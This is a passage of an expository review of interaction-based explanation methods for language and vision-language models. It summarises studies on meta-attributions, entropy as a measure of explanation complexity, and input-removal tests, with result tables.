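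The method works with any attribution computable on masked inputs, including gradients and attention-based scores. With Shapley values, the influence of $j$ on $i$ equals that of $i$ on $j$, but with gradient-based methods the two can differ.

Baniecki and colleagues tested whether the method could match words to the right parts of a picture. They arranged four photographs in a grid and measured the fraction of the interaction that linked each object's name to the photograph showing it. When the text named all four objects, Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based method, scored 0.25 on a CLIP model, the same as chance, while the tested method's meta-attributions scored 0.84. Grad-ECLIP's score is about what one would expect, since an ordinary attribution gives each part of the picture one number and can't link it to a particular word.

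Exact calculation is practical for fewer than about 20 players (here, words), and longer inputs require sampling. Baniecki and colleagues describe their results for language models as a showcase of a few prompts, and they acknowledge that interactions require more computation and more mental effort from the user.

### How complex are interaction explanations?

Attributions for single words are especially limited when a task involves comparing two texts. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives the example of a fact-checking model that must match "Rodney" in a claim to "Rodney" in the evidence. Scores for individual words can mark both names as important without showing that the match between them supports the claim.

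*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares three kinds of explanation for such tasks: single tokens, pairs of tokens from the two texts, and pairs of longer spans. It uses the entropy of Bhatt and colleagues, treating each pair as one item. Because the number of possible items differs, it scores equally long lists of the top-ranked items for each input. The table shows the average entropy for explanations based on Shapley values. SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, and FEVER is a fact-checking dataset.

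| Model and dataset | Tokens | Token pairs | Span pairs | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 2.08 | 1.72 | 2.05 | 2.62 |
| BERT, FEVER | 2.76 | 3.12 | 2.78 | 3.18 |
| BART, SNLI | 1.86 | 2.50 | 1.90 | 2.76 |
| BART, FEVER | 2.82 | 3.30 | 2.73 | 3.38 |

Token pairs have the highest entropy in 9 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method, but the lowest in the first row of the table. Sun and colleagues nonetheless write that token pairs are consistently the most complex.

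Explanations with similar entropies can differ in how much they give the reader to read. For BERT on SNLI, the effective number is about eight for both tokens and span pairs. Eight tokens make up at most eight words, but eight span pairs contain at least 16, some of which may repeat, and the reader also has to understand how the spans in each pair are connected.

Entropy also discards the sign and size of the interactions, which distinguish AND from OR. All three pairs have an interaction value of 1/3 under AND and −2/3 under OR. After conversion to shares, both sets have an entropy of $\ln 3$, so the score again fails to separate a model that needs every feature from one that needs only one of them, whichever it is.

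### Removing inputs to see which are enough

When there are only a few features, the simplest solution is to remove some and run the model after each removal. For the five rules with three features, removing each feature alone and then each pair takes six runs, which is enough to distinguish all five. With 100 features, the same procedure takes 5,050 runs and could still miss interactions that appear only when three or more features are missing.

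Grouping the features makes this approach computationally feasible. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, study models that receive two inputs, such as a picture and a text. They run each model with both inputs and with each one alone, then check whether each input alone gives the same answer as both together. If only one does, that input was decisive. If both do, either was enough, as with OR. If neither does, the model needed both, as with AND. A Shapley-based text share of 50% could occur in either of the last two cases.

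The study covers ten vision-language models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. It also prompts the models for the answer each input alone would have supported, and classifies their replies the same way. The table gives the percentage of cases in each category, pooled over the ten models.

| Task | Category | From running the model | From the model's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres from a plot summary and poster | both needed | 38% | 14.3% |
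| Film genres from a plot summary and poster | text decisive | 25.5% | 48.8% |
| Odd or even functions, as text and graph | either enough | 80.9% | 92.6% |
| Maximum flow in a network, as text and picture | either enough | 54.6% | 88.3% |
| Driving questions, two sets of camera views | either enough | 59.3% | 41.3% |

In the second and third tasks, the text and the picture contain the same information, so a model that processes both correctly should be able to use either alone. For maximum flow, either input alone was enough only about 55% of the time, so redundant data doesn't guarantee that a model will treat the inputs as interchangeable.

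Models' own predictions of how often their answers would change are a poor substitute for running the test. When Javadov and colleagues gave a model one input and then restored the other, the median rate of changed answers was 70.1% for film genres. The median rate the models had predicted was at most 9.6% on any task.

The categories depend on how strictly the test compares answers. For films, the full set of genres must match, so if a model answers "drama" from the text alone and "drama, romance" from both inputs, the test treats the answers as different. This could inflate the share of cases where both inputs seem necessary. When there are only a few possible answers, as with odd and even functions, the answer from a single input can also match the answer from both inputs by luck. The driving results come from only 55 questions.

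The test also can't distinguish AND from exclusive-or, since in both cases neither input alone reproduces the joint answer. A run with neither input would help, because removing both changes the output of AND but not that of exclusive-or. Because the test treats each picture or text as a single unit, a result of "either enough" doesn't show which words or regions the model used.
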